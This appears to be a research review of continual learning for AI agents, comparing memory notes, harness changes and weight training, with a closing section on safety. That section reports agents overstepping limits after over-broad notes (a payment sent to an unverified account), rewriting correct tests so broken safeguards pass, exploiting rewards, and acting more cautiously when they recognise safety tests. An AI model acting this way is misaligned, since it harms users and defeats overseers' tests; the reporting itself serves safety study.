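ReasoningBank never rewrites the system prompt, and each lesson affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it. Under domain drift, once the store contained lessons from a group of tasks, the agent never retrieved a lesson from another domain for tasks in that group, and there was no forgetting.

Before that point, every lesson it retrieved came from the wrong group, because ReasoningBank always returns the nearest match, however distant. Lessons from the first two databases lowered accuracy on thrombosis questions by 3.5 points before that block began. A minimum similarity threshold would exclude some of these lessons, but it would be hard to set because questions about different databases had a similarity of about 0.60 to 0.64, hardly higher than the 0.56 to 0.63 between unrelated kinds of task.

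Workflow drift is harder still. The two groups of BFCL requests concern the same services in nearly the same words, and only the missing details set them apart. Requests with missing details had an average similarity of 0.837 to the closest stored request from their own group and 0.840 to the closest from the other group. By the end, 52% of the lessons retrieved for these requests came from the wrong group, about what random selection would give with 50 lessons from each. The accuracy gain on these requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5, although the store still contained every lesson from the first block.

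### What kind of memory transfers?

A lesson's level of detail also affects whether it helps with other tasks. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) gave an agent 200 tasks of one kind, then 200 of another, and tested it on both. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the first kind was "put X in Y" and the second was "put a clean X in Y". The agent, which used Qwen-Plus, kept either full trajectories or short insights drawn from them.

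With trajectories as its memory, the agent scored 80.5% on the cleaning tasks when it had practised only those, and 71.0% when it had practised the simpler tasks first. With insights, practising the simpler tasks first raised the score from 65.5% to 72.0%. Trajectories were therefore much better than insights when the agent practised only the cleaning tasks, but the two were about equal when it practised both kinds. The drop with trajectories was concentrated on tasks that the agent couldn't solve without memory, where success fell by 26.1 points.

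In one failed task, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge and retrieved a trajectory in which it had put a bowl away without washing it. It reasoned that a bowl on the dining table was probably clean and put it in the fridge unwashed. An insight such as "check countertops and tables first" can't mislead the agent this way because it doesn't contain a full sequence of actions.

In a second environment, a grid world called BabyAI, the agent first practiced reaching objects, picking them up and opening doors, and later practiced finding an object. Hu and colleagues stored each insight as a separate entry. Practice on the first tasks raised accuracy on the later ones by 15 points, but the later practice lowered accuracy on the first tasks by 10. The store had filled with nearly identical advice about searching rooms, which the agent kept retrieving instead of the older insights. Hu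 and colleagues call this memory dilution.

Despite the 15-point gain, the agent ended up scoring slightly lower on both the first and later tasks than an agent with no memory. Its accuracy on the later tasks rose from 32% to 47%, compared with 49% without memory. Its accuracy on the first tasks fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, compared with 70% without memory.

When the agent stored all the insights from a task as one bundle, it forgot nothing about the first tasks, but only because it had gained nothing on them. It scored 65.5% on them both before and after the later practice. A stability score can therefore be misleading without absolute accuracy. The experiment covered only one pair of tasks in each environment, with two runs per setting, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

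### New tools and helpers

Developers also change harnesses by adding tools, skills and subagents. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether these additions alone can make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. They arranged 802 tasks into 17 streams with 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents. The harness grew in stages, starting with the items that most tasks needed, and nothing was removed. In the main test, the agent kept no notes between stages, so the larger harness was the only systematic change.

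In the results summary of Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, the largest average relative losses on earlier tasks were 5.3% when tools were added, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. The last figure needs caution because, according to the project's website, it comes from a set of 63 tasks called Agents' Last Exam. The agent passed only about 4% of them, or two or three tasks, so a single extra failure could cause a drop of that size.

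On a larger set of business tasks, the lead agent could act only through specialists. It changed which specialists it called more often on tasks it had forgotten how to do (25%) than on tasks it could still do (13%). It more often failed by no longer calling a specialist that had been part of the earlier solution, and rarely by calling an irrelevant new one.

A larger harness was often better overall. A GPT-5 agent passed 30.2% of the business tasks with the full catalogue of tools, and 26.0% with only the tools each task was supposed to need. However, it used almost three times as many tokens with the full catalogue. Adding skills made almost no difference to the pass rate, probably because a skill can't distract the agent until the agent looks it up.

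Ke and colleagues also let agents learn as the harness grew. On the business tasks, the best memory method raised the pass rate from 30.2% to 38.6% when agents had the full set of tools. On Agents' Last Exam, GEPA and Meta-Harness improved performance on earlier tasks, but scored −28.5% and −11.1% on adapting to new tasks. Protecting old abilities therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will use new tools well.

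### Rejecting edits that break old tasks

One remedy is to test every edit on tasks the agent could already do. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compared one such method, RELAI-VCL, with GEPA and Meta-Harness. Each method revised a GPT-5.5 agent on a set of hard terminal tasks, then revised it again after new tasks were added to the set. The table shows success on the full set.

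| Method | After the first revision (%) | After the second revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 72.7 | 77.3 |

GEPA's first revision didn't carry over to the new tasks. It had expanded the prompt from 5 lines to 103, and the added text included details of individual tasks. Meta-Harness made more general fixes, which did carry over, but its second revision made the agent worse.

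These results are suggestive at best. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 44, which suggests 22 tasks with two attempts at each. If so, GEPA succeeded on one fewer attempt than the unrevised agent and two fewer than RELAI-VCL. Wang and colleagues also work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

### Limiting where a lesson applies

Testing on old tasks can't protect performance on tasks the agent hasn't seen yet. A simpler precaution is to use each lesson only for the kind of task that produced it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine families of code-repair tasks, such as fixing mistakes in boundary conditions or in the order of results. The model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, could propose a new skill of up to 360 characters in each of 12 rounds. Results on a set of tests determined whether each skill was kept.

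In the first experiment, the researchers took eight skills for boundary conditions that had already passed the tests and varied only where the agent applied them. The skills raised the average score on boundary tasks by 0.398, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by 0.461 on tasks about missing values and by 0.234 on rotation tasks. In the second experiment, the researchers ran 27 complete streams, in which the agent could later learn skills for other task families. The table gives average scores over each stream.

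| Use of skills | Same eight skills | 27 complete streams | Accepted skills that lowered the next score, 27 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new skills | 0.775 | 0.793 | – |
| On every task | 0.713 | 0.785 | 6 of 12 |
| Only on the original family | 0.816 | 0.848 | 0 of 63 |

The first experiment is the clearest evidence in this area that a correct lesson can do harm just by being supplied for the wrong task. It also shows that this harm can be avoided without discarding the lesson.

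However, the agent was told which family each task belonged to. When a trained router predicted the family instead, the average score over the 27 streams fell from 0.848 to 0.810, and 14 of 46 accepted skills hurt performance on another family. In a separate test at the end of the streams, the agent scored 0.764 with the original instructions. The right skill raised this to 0.862, while a skill from the wrong family lowered it to 0.686. BFCL's two kinds of request would be especially hard for a router to separate.

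Strict testing became less useful once each skill was confined to its family. A looser test accepted 287 skills instead of 63, and although eleven of the 287 lowered the next score, the final score rose from 0.862 to 0.953. A model that already does well has less to gain from learning or from protection against forgetting. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 0.909 with no new skills and 0.914 with skills confined to their families, a difference within the noise.

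Real tasks seldom come with family labels, so a skill can state the conditions under which it applies. For a rule about starting Redis, the condition might be that the project's configuration mentions it. In *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026), each skill includes such conditions and a checklist of what the agent should be seen to do. The checklist may be too lenient if an attempt meets it but fails, or too strict if an attempt succeeds without meeting it. In either case, a model proposes a correction, which the system accepts only if the checklist predicts past results at least as well as before. The system succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of tasks in a simulated shop, but Ma and colleagues also trained the model's weights, so these figures don't measure the effect of the skills alone.

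Small sets of added weights can be kept separate in the same way. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) freezes the original model and trains a separate LoRA adapter on the lesson from each failure. A router loads the adapter whose original task is most similar to the new one. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised success by 8.9 to 17.0 points on three benchmarks and beat a shared file of written lessons. Part of the gain came from retrying failed tasks, since on the benchmark with the 17.0-point gain, up to three attempts without the method raised success by 10.9 points. New adapters can't overwrite old ones, but loading the wrong adapter made the agent worse than the original model.

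## Memory and weight updates compared on the same tasks

Few experiments test written notes and weight updates on the same tasks and score them the same way. *Continual-ARC*, a benchmark that Daniel Lenton, Yusha Arif and Haris Mahmood published in November 2026, does so with puzzles from ARC, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for example by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The agent has to work out the rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

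### Paying for feedback

The benchmark presents 25 rules over 200 rounds, so each rule comes up eight times. A program generates a new grid each time, so the agent can reuse the rule but not an old answer. About four rules are active at once. Each appears in short bursts, sometimes more than a hundred rounds apart. The agent sees a label for the rule, so it doesn't have to recognise a returning rule from the grid alone.

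In each round, the agent can submit an answer, and it learns only whether the answer was right. It can also ask for a demonstration, which is another solved grid for the same rule. A wrong answer and a demonstration each cost one unit, with a limit of eight of each, and a puzzle that the agent never solves costs all 16 units. The score is

budget used = 100 × cost / 16

An agent that asks for three demonstrations, gives one wrong answer and then solves the puzzle uses 4 units, or 25% of the budget. If it fails the next puzzle, it uses 100% of the budget on that one and averages 62.5% over the two. An agent that remembers a rule perfectly can solve the puzzle immediately and use nothing.

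A strong model may spend little without having learned anything, so Lenton and colleagues also run each agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle. After the 200 rounds they freeze the agent and give it two tests. The "seen" test has 100 fresh grids for the 25 familiar rules, and the "unseen" test has 100 puzzles with rules that never came up. If U is the average budget used and U₀ is the figure for the wiped agent, the share saved is

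S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

On seen rules, the small model Qwen3.5-9B used 84.0% of the budget without any learning and 36.0% after weight training, which is 57% less (48.0/84.0).

### What notes, programs and training saved

The two simplest methods don't use an agent harness. A demonstration cache stores every demonstration the model has bought and shows it again at no charge. A program library prompts the model to write a Python program for the rule, keeps the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it when the rule comes up again.

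The main experiments use Prime Agent, a harness that lets a model edit its own notes and skills. Lenton and colleagues tested it as shipped and with "expert guidance", which adds advice on how to play and instructions to follow the program library's procedure. They also had a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, play the whole stream and write notes for the small model.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, seen | Qwen3.5-9B, unseen | GLM-5.3 Flash, seen | GLM-5.3 Flash, unseen |
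|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration cache | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Harness as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Harness with expert guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM's notes, no guidance | 0.06 | 0.03 | – | – |
| GLM's notes, both models guided | 0.34 | −0.05 | – | – |
| All of GLM's files in every prompt, both guided | 0.64 | 0.02 | – | – |
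| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

With either model, the harness as shipped saved less than a cache that only replays old demonstrations. One reason is the loading problem Lorica described, where the harness usually left out the rule GLM needed. GLM used 10.6% of the budget when the right rule was loaded and 23.7% when it wasn't. Two more runs of the same stream went better. Over all three runs, GLM's own notes saved 0.25 on seen rules and 0.08 on unseen ones, so written notes can help a little with new puzzles.

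Only the trained weights made a large difference on unseen rules. The program library's result is unsurprising, because a program for one rule doesn't solve another. But the rules share many basic operations, such as shifting objects or filling cells, and a library of those could in principle help with new rules. Lenton and colleagues told GLM to build one. It saved 75 functions, and only one was used in programs for two different rules. They then gave GLM 131 ready-made functions from which the stream's rules are built. It used them in fewer than a tenth of the test puzzles, with no measurable saving. An agent also can't use a library of functions to identify which rule a new puzzle follows, and demonstrations accounted for 1.86 of the 2.60 units that GLM used on an average unseen puzzle.

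The researchers trained the small model with DAgger, a method from 2011. The small model played the puzzles itself. GLM then wrote its own response to each situation the small model had reached, and training made the small model more likely to respond the same way. GLM had a page of playing advice that the small model never saw. The updates went into a LoRA adapter, and training after each round used all the games so far. This is a form of replay, and the researchers found no measurable forgetting of rules that had not come up for a long time.

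For the 200 puzzles, training took 263 hours of GPU time and cost about $1,180, and GLM's answers cost another $71. Of the 177 training phases, 152 produced no improvement and ended with the same adapter they had started with.

### Which notes make a fair comparison?

The trained model learned from a stronger model that had expert advice, while the harness as shipped had neither. The difference between 0.57 and −0.01 therefore reflects the benefit of a teacher as well as that of changing weights.

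GLM's notes remove part of that advantage, but the small model seldom read them. In the last 50 rounds, it opened the program for the current rule 7 times when only GLM had guidance. When both models had the guidance, it did so 30 times and saved 0.34. This condition still tests whether a weak model can find its notes as much as whether notes are useful.

The fairest comparison put all 71 of GLM's files, about 89,000 tokens, into every prompt, using a context window enlarged to fit them. The small model then saved 0.64 on seen rules, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.57 it saved with trained weights. On unseen rules it saved 0.02, compared with 0.29 with trained weights. GLM also wrote the small model a letter, choosing the content to help as much as possible on future puzzles, but this didn't help with unseen rules either.

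Even here, the two students didn't receive the same material. The training examples totaled 21.3 million tokens, 162 times what fits in the small model's usual context window, and showed GLM's reasoning in situations the small model had reached. Notes can't hold that much. This is a limitation of notes, but it also means the experiment compares students that were taught different amounts.

Some of the small model's gain also came from learning to write actions that the harness could read. Before training, it often failed to do this, and it solved only 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the harness, compared with 31 when it answered directly. Measured against the direct version, training reduced the budget used on unseen rules from 74.1% to 60.4%, a saving of about 0.18 instead of 0.29. The page of advice also explains part of the gain. An untrained model with that page solved 22 to 33 unseen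 puzzles, depending on the run. The trained model solved 47 to 52, so it does seem to have become better at solving puzzles.

The saving on unseen rules rose to 0.40 when the system served two users, each with 25 different rules. With four users it was 0.39, but retraining from scratch on all their data gave 0.46. The training data grew in both variety and amount, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

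For a deployed agent, the main weakness of this evidence is that it depends on a stronger teacher model, GLM. Lenton and colleagues also tried training the small model on its own successes, but progress stalled after a few early wins. When they had it learn from itself after showing it GLM's moves, it played worse than before. GLM solved about 94% of the unseen puzzles in the same harness without any training, so a company with access to GLM would do better to use it directly. Lenton and colleagues did not train the weights of a strong model, which is the case that matters most for products.

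### Three harnesses on GPT-6 Luna

Lenton and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in Prime Agent, Hermes and OpenClaw to check whether the poor results of the harness as shipped were specific to Prime Agent or to the models. GPT-6 Luna's weights are closed, so there was no trained version. The table gives the share saved on seen rules at the model's high reasoning setting.

| Harness | As shipped | Asked to save useful notes | Expert guidance |
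|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent | −0.05 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Hermes | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| OpenClaw | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

For comparison, the demonstration cache saved 0.51 and the program library 0.73.

The three harnesses failed in different ways. In Prime Agent, GPT-6 Luna never marked an entry as global in 600 sessions, so nothing carried over. Hermes loaded its skills almost every time a rule returned, but at this setting they contained only general advice about solving puzzles. OpenClaw promotes a memory to its permanent file after the agent has searched for it several times, and no memory ever qualified.

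When the researchers asked OpenClaw's agent to save notes, it wrote 84, and 50 of them named a specific rule. But it opened the right note on only one of the 131 returns in the surviving log. A sentence or two in the expert guidance helped far more than these notes did, by telling the agent where to keep each program and to look there first, which it did.

In these runs, Prime Agent's Python skills, including the one for reviewing its own notes, failed to load, and OpenClaw's memory search wasn't set up in the runs as shipped. When the researchers repeated some games with other models and the skills installed, the results differed by no more than chance would explain. The agents were told at the start that puzzles would return with new grids, so they had good reason to take notes.

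None of the harnesses saved a reliable amount on unseen rules, even with guidance. The first results on harder puzzles look similar. On ARC-AGI-2, Kimi K3.1 Pro saved 0.66 on seen rules with expert guidance and nothing on unseen ones. On ARC-AGI-3's games, the same model solved 65.8% of levels in Prime Agent, whether its memory was kept or wiped. It solved 25.8% without a harness, so the benefit came from how the harness let it play, not from its memory.

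### Can text memory be enough?

People who expect text to be enough for continual learning separate an agent's knowledge of its job from its general ability. After each task, the agent writes a few short notes that it always sees and longer documentation that it can open when needed. General ability improves when the developer releases a new model, which uses the same notes.

An agent can keep adding notes to its context window for weeks or months before running out of space. Suppose the window holds 1 million tokens and the agent reserves half of it for the current task. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, it would fill the remaining 500,000 tokens in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, this would take 500 days. Long before then, a newer model will probably be available that can shorten the notes and perhaps read a longer window.

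Developers can also train a model to write better notes. One proposal is to have the model write notes after one task, run further tasks with those notes, and reward the combined result minus a penalty for length. Including some unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. Memory-R1 and Memory-R2 already train memory in a similar way. In Anthropic's tests, newer Claude models also took better notes with less prompting.

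The best objection is that a new release contains only what its developer could train on. Many businesses won't allow training on their internal work, so a skill specific to one company may never reach the weights. The model would then have to learn that skill from notes, and in *Continual-ARC* even a full set of notes in every prompt didn't make the small model better at new puzzles. Supporters of text memory can answer that a stronger model would need less teaching, since GLM solved nearly all the unseen puzzles without learning anything from the stream.

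The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more fundamental objection in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026). He imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, or develop the subject further.

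His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication. Working through the books for several weeks changes a student's brain, so the sentence later makes sense. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to work out the whole subject again for each token it produces.

A model processes text through a fixed series of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, including those for earlier tokens. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another while the model produces one token. Real training often takes millions of gradient descent steps, but one commenter argues that the number a model could imitate this way can grow only in proportion to its layers, however long its context window is.

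The strongest reply is that a model can write down what it has worked out. Each token it writes carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom for the next round of processing to use. L layers and T tokens allow up to L × T sequential steps, so 100 layers and 10,000 tokens would allow up to a million steps. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to how it processes text, and use that explanation to work out the next concept. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that turn out to help.

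Byrnes answers that the model's own explanation is only more text to read, like another page of the textbook, and that the model must still understand it quickly enough to choose the next token. A token also carries much less information than the internal values that produced it. The central disagreement is whether any text could make a deep new concept usable that quickly. Nobody in the discussion knew of anyone who had run the experiment. Byrnes's supporting evidence, such as models struggling with unusual private codebases, dates from March 2026, and models have improved a great deal since.

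Another reply is that text may be inadequate for inventing a field like linear algebra, but most work doesn't require anything comparable. Even AI research relies mainly on statistics, machine learning and programming, which models already know from training. The note about Redis didn't need a new concept. This reply seems right for most office and coding work, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's claim for original science.

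Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights. The small model in *Continual-ARC* only copied a stronger one, which is not the kind of training he defends, so its success doesn't test his view. It supports the more modest claim that training can pass on some skills that notes from the same teacher can't.

### HaMo: notes for now, weights for later

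Notes take effect on the next task, while training can improve how well a model uses them. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (Bi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines notes and training in a system called HaMo. It learns in stages, each with a new batch of tasks and expert solutions to them.

For every solution, a language model writes an "experience card" that records the task, the starting situation and an outline of the strategy. All the cards stay in memory. When a new task begins, the harness retrieves a matching card and adds it to the prompt.

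HaMo puts only some of the solutions into the weights. It finds the three most similar cards for each card in the batch to see how widely each card could be useful. It then repeatedly picks the card that covers the most tasks not yet covered. Suppose card A would be retrieved for six tasks, card B for five of the same six, and card C for two others. HaMo picks A and then C, because B covers no new tasks. It stops when further cards would add little.

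At the end of each stage, HaMo trains a single LoRA adapter on the full solutions behind the chosen cards, mixed with solutions from earlier stages. Each training example includes a matching card, so the model practises applying a general strategy to a particular situation. The system can delete cards after training on them, but Bi and colleagues switched this off in their experiments.

Qwen3-8B was trained on science experiments (ScienceWorld), then household tasks (ALFWorld), then online shopping (WebShop), with one weight update after each. The table shows the final scores out of 100.

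| Method | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
| Cards only | 39.4 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| Weights only | 24.6 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| HaMo | 52.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 |

Cards alone made little difference, like the notes Qwen3.5-9B read in the puzzle experiments. Training alone worked well for each new kind of task, but the model's ScienceWorld score fell from 54.0 to 24.6 as it moved on to other tasks. HaMo kept its initial ScienceWorld score of 52.4 and did nearly as well as training alone, or slightly better, on the later tasks.

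It isn't clear that the cards caused this. The weights-only version also lacked the old solutions that HaMo mixes into its training, and replay is a well-established way to reduce forgetting. A version with replay but no cards would have separated the two effects, but Bi and colleagues didn't run one. HaMo also forgot when shopping tasks came first and household tasks last, with its ScienceWorld score falling from 55.2 to 47.4.

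In a simpler test, the model received ScienceWorld tasks in four batches of the same kind. HaMo's score on the full test set rose from 38.1 after the first batch to 60.5 after the fourth, while the version with only cards stayed close to the original model's score. HaMo scored slightly lower than the cards-only version after the first batch, so the weight updates took more than one batch to produce an advantage.

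One shopping task shows how a card might help. A user wanted caramel wafers of a certain size for under $60. The original model bought hazelnut wafers and scored 25. HaMo, which had a card with an instruction to recheck each requirement before buying, looked through the available flavours, tried to select caramel, checked the price and scored 100. But the clicks on flavour and size had no visible effect, so the extra care may not explain the higher score.

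HaMo depends on expert solutions, as the trained model in *Continual-ARC* depended on GLM. An agent that learns from its own work would have to decide which of its attempts were worth copying and how often to train. HaMo trained only after finishing a whole benchmark, while the *Continual-ARC* model was trained after nearly every round, and most of that training was wasted.

### Other ways to combine them

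In the simplest arrangement, which needs no new methods, an agent could keep its lessons as text for a few months, and the developer could then add the successful ones to the next model's training data if customers allowed it.

A faster option is to have one network produce weight changes for another. A commenter on Byrnes's post points to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026. It trains a separate network to read new material and immediately generate a LoRA adapter for the language model, without the usual rounds of gradient descent. If this worked reliably on an agent's own experience, the agent could add a lesson to its weights almost as quickly as it writes a note to a file. Byrnes doesn't regard it as real continual learning, because quickly storing a document's contents doesn't let a model build deep new understanding over a long time.

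## How learning after release can change goals and outdate safety tests

An agent that keeps learning after release gradually becomes a different system from the one its developer tested, whether it learns through notes, weights or both. Developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests, and test whether it does, before release. Later learning can undo that training, and the existing test report won't reflect the change.

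### Testing a system that keeps changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before release, evaluators confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. If its weights stay frozen, these findings hold until the next version.

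Now suppose that CodeBot adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its work. Over six months, it may learn a lot about exploiting vulnerabilities from security researchers with legitimate reasons to discuss them. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are professionals testing their own systems. Most of them are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that complying usually satisfies the user, and it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of safety tests and answer those more cautiously. The evaluators' findings no longer describe CodeBot, even though nobody has attacked it.

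In the notation used earlier, the test and the later use draw from different distributions:

test before release: y ~ π_θ(0)(· | x, c(0))
use at time t: y ~ π_θ(t)(· | x, c(t))

Training after release changes the weights θ, which hold the model's safety training. Updating only the harness c leaves that training intact, but the model may still behave differently with c(t) than it did with c(0).

Small losses in safety can add up over many updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules at each update. After 50 updates it keeps about 61% of its original compliance (0.99^50), although no single update looked alarming. The calculation assumes that every update reduces compliance by the same proportion. A developer would notice the decline much earlier by comparing each version with the original release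 instead of with the previous version.

Learning after release can also defeat the precaution of filtering dangerous information out of training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post about language model agents, points out that an agent could learn the missing information while in use. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a complete set of training examples.

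### Why months of memory are hard to reproduce

A developer could try to solve the problem by testing the model with a realistic memory store. A language model can invent thousands of notes, so matching the size of a real store is fairly easy. According to the post, which draws on an argument by Alex Mallen, the chains of cause and effect in a real store are much harder to imitate. An agent might try an approach in March, change it after a customer complains in April, and write a note in June that makes sense only in light of both events. To get such notes before release, the developer would have to run the agent for months in something close to its real job.

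*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a single event can matter. The researchers ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds with simulated users, let it build up its own memory, and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The test at round 50 gave no warning. Ten requests are too few to show how often such collapses happen, but no test could include every event that might cause one.

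Testing the agent regularly after release would catch some of these changes, but it would take considerable resources if every customer's agent has its own memory. The Oxford initiative adds that a system which learns from all its interactions will also learn from the tests, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer. Testing a copy and then discarding it would prevent the deployed agent from learning from the tests.

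Some companies may test agents with empty memories and assume the results still apply once the agents have learned. The post expresses cautious optimism that this will be good enough for agents that learn through text and can change only within limits. Several experiments with text memory give reason to doubt it.

### When the job rewards bad conduct

The post describes three ways an agent's goals could change after release: rewards on the job, reflection whose conclusions it saves, and the influence of other agents that share its memory.

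During training, the developer can remove tasks that reward bad conduct. After release, customers choose the tasks, and the post argues that an agent that keeps learning will become better at whatever those tasks reward. It compares this to human work, where people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and people in sales may become more manipulative.

For this to change an agent's goals, some jobs have to reward conduct the developer wouldn't want, the agent has to apply the lesson beyond the situation where it was rewarded, and the changes have to build up faster than anyone corrects them. Cursor's production training met the first condition, because Composer learned to exploit flaws in its reward, but not the third, because engineers fixed those flaws.

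There is also evidence that training a model's weights on bad examples affects its behavior beyond the subject of those examples. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes fine-tuning four open-weight models on ordinary instructions mixed with faulty medical answers. Even when only 1% of the examples were faulty, the models became more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Training models on conversations that biased users had preferred also made them less honest. This second setup is closer to what could happen if an agent learned from its customers.

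Shao and colleagues tested the same idea with frozen weights. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and user ratings followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the histories. When given the histories, they behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. That fell to 51.4% when the prompt described the memories as references that shouldn't replace the agent's own judgement.

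*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeated this test with 11 newer models. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for four of them, without and then with the histories.

| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
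| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The seven models not shown also became much less safe, so the original result wasn't limited to 2025 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same histories but never followed them, which shows a model can read about a rewarded shortcut without taking it.

In both versions of the test, researchers wrote the histories and placed them directly in the context window. The results show what models do with a misleading record, but not how often an agent would create one itself. The refund experiment is better evidence on that point, because the agent's own work produced the memory.

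The argument about rewards would fail if developers kept correcting the agent as it learned. One proposal in the post is to add a little character training, which reinforces the developer's intended values, before each day's updated model is redeployed. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that a little may not be enough. They gave a model a short round of safety training to repair the damage from training on its own data, but its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the damage.

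### Safety can fall after harmless work

An agent can also become less safe even when its task doesn't reward harmful behavior. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on real software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful programs. With no memory, it refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With the same weights but its strategies in the context window, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%.

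Revising the harness had a similar effect. An automatic search improved an agent's workflow for ordinary programming problems over 20 rounds, and the agent's refusal rate for harmful programs fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In the new workflow, the model made three attempts and then chose the best one. This looked safe, but the selection step favoured detailed answers, so it could select a working malicious program over a harmless simulation.

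Saved tools also led to unsafe results. In 25 cases, an agent could write a tool for a harmless task, such as a program that unpacks files without checking where they will go, and reuse it where it might be dangerous. The results were unsafe 65.5% of the time on average in the 2025 study, and 24% to 56% of the time for the 11 newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had ignored the misleading ratings, was unsafe in 40% of these cases.

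*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) largely rules out one possible explanation for the results with notes, that any extra text distracts a model from its safety training. The agents in the study used ReasoningBank to collect lessons from harmless web tasks, then received harmful requests. With the lessons, GPT-4o's rate of carrying out the requests rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. With neutral instructions of the same length instead, the rates were 38% and 17%.

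Zhao and colleagues then looked at individual cases in which memory had made the agent unsafe. Most of the lessons involved described how to get things done, which seems to have made the agent more willing to act and less likely to refuse. In a simulated household, however, some lessons only taught the agent to format its commands correctly, which made it better at carrying out harmful requests but no more willing to try. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this explained 39% of the cases.

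### How a narrow permission becomes a general rule

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on newer models. In one, a user asks an agent to do a small chore, such as deleting old benchmark results. The agent asks for confirmation, and the user tells it to go ahead without checking. The agent finishes the chore and writes a note. In a new session, it receives this note along with an unrelated task where a mistake would be serious.

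With one such note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied a payment configuration that sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It did so in all ten trials with the note and in none of the ten without it.

Liang and colleagues separate two possible errors. Let sc(H) be the set of situations in which the lesson from an experience H is justified, and sc(m) the set that the resulting note m covers as written. The agent has written too broad a note if

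sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

The note covers at least one situation where the lesson isn't justified. For example, a note telling the agent never to ask this user for confirmation is too broad, because the user gave permission for only one deletion. The agent can also make the second error, applying a lesson more broadly than the note's wording allows. Raw transcripts, which contain exactly what the user said, still led Sonnet 4.6 to act unsafely in about a third of the tasks.

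In a separate experiment, agents first completed ten sessions in which the program was correct and the software test was outdated, so changing the test was the right fix. They then faced 50 cases in which a correct test failed because a safeguard was broken. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to any unknown user role. The agents should have kept the test and reported the fault, but many rewrote the test so that the faulty result would pass.

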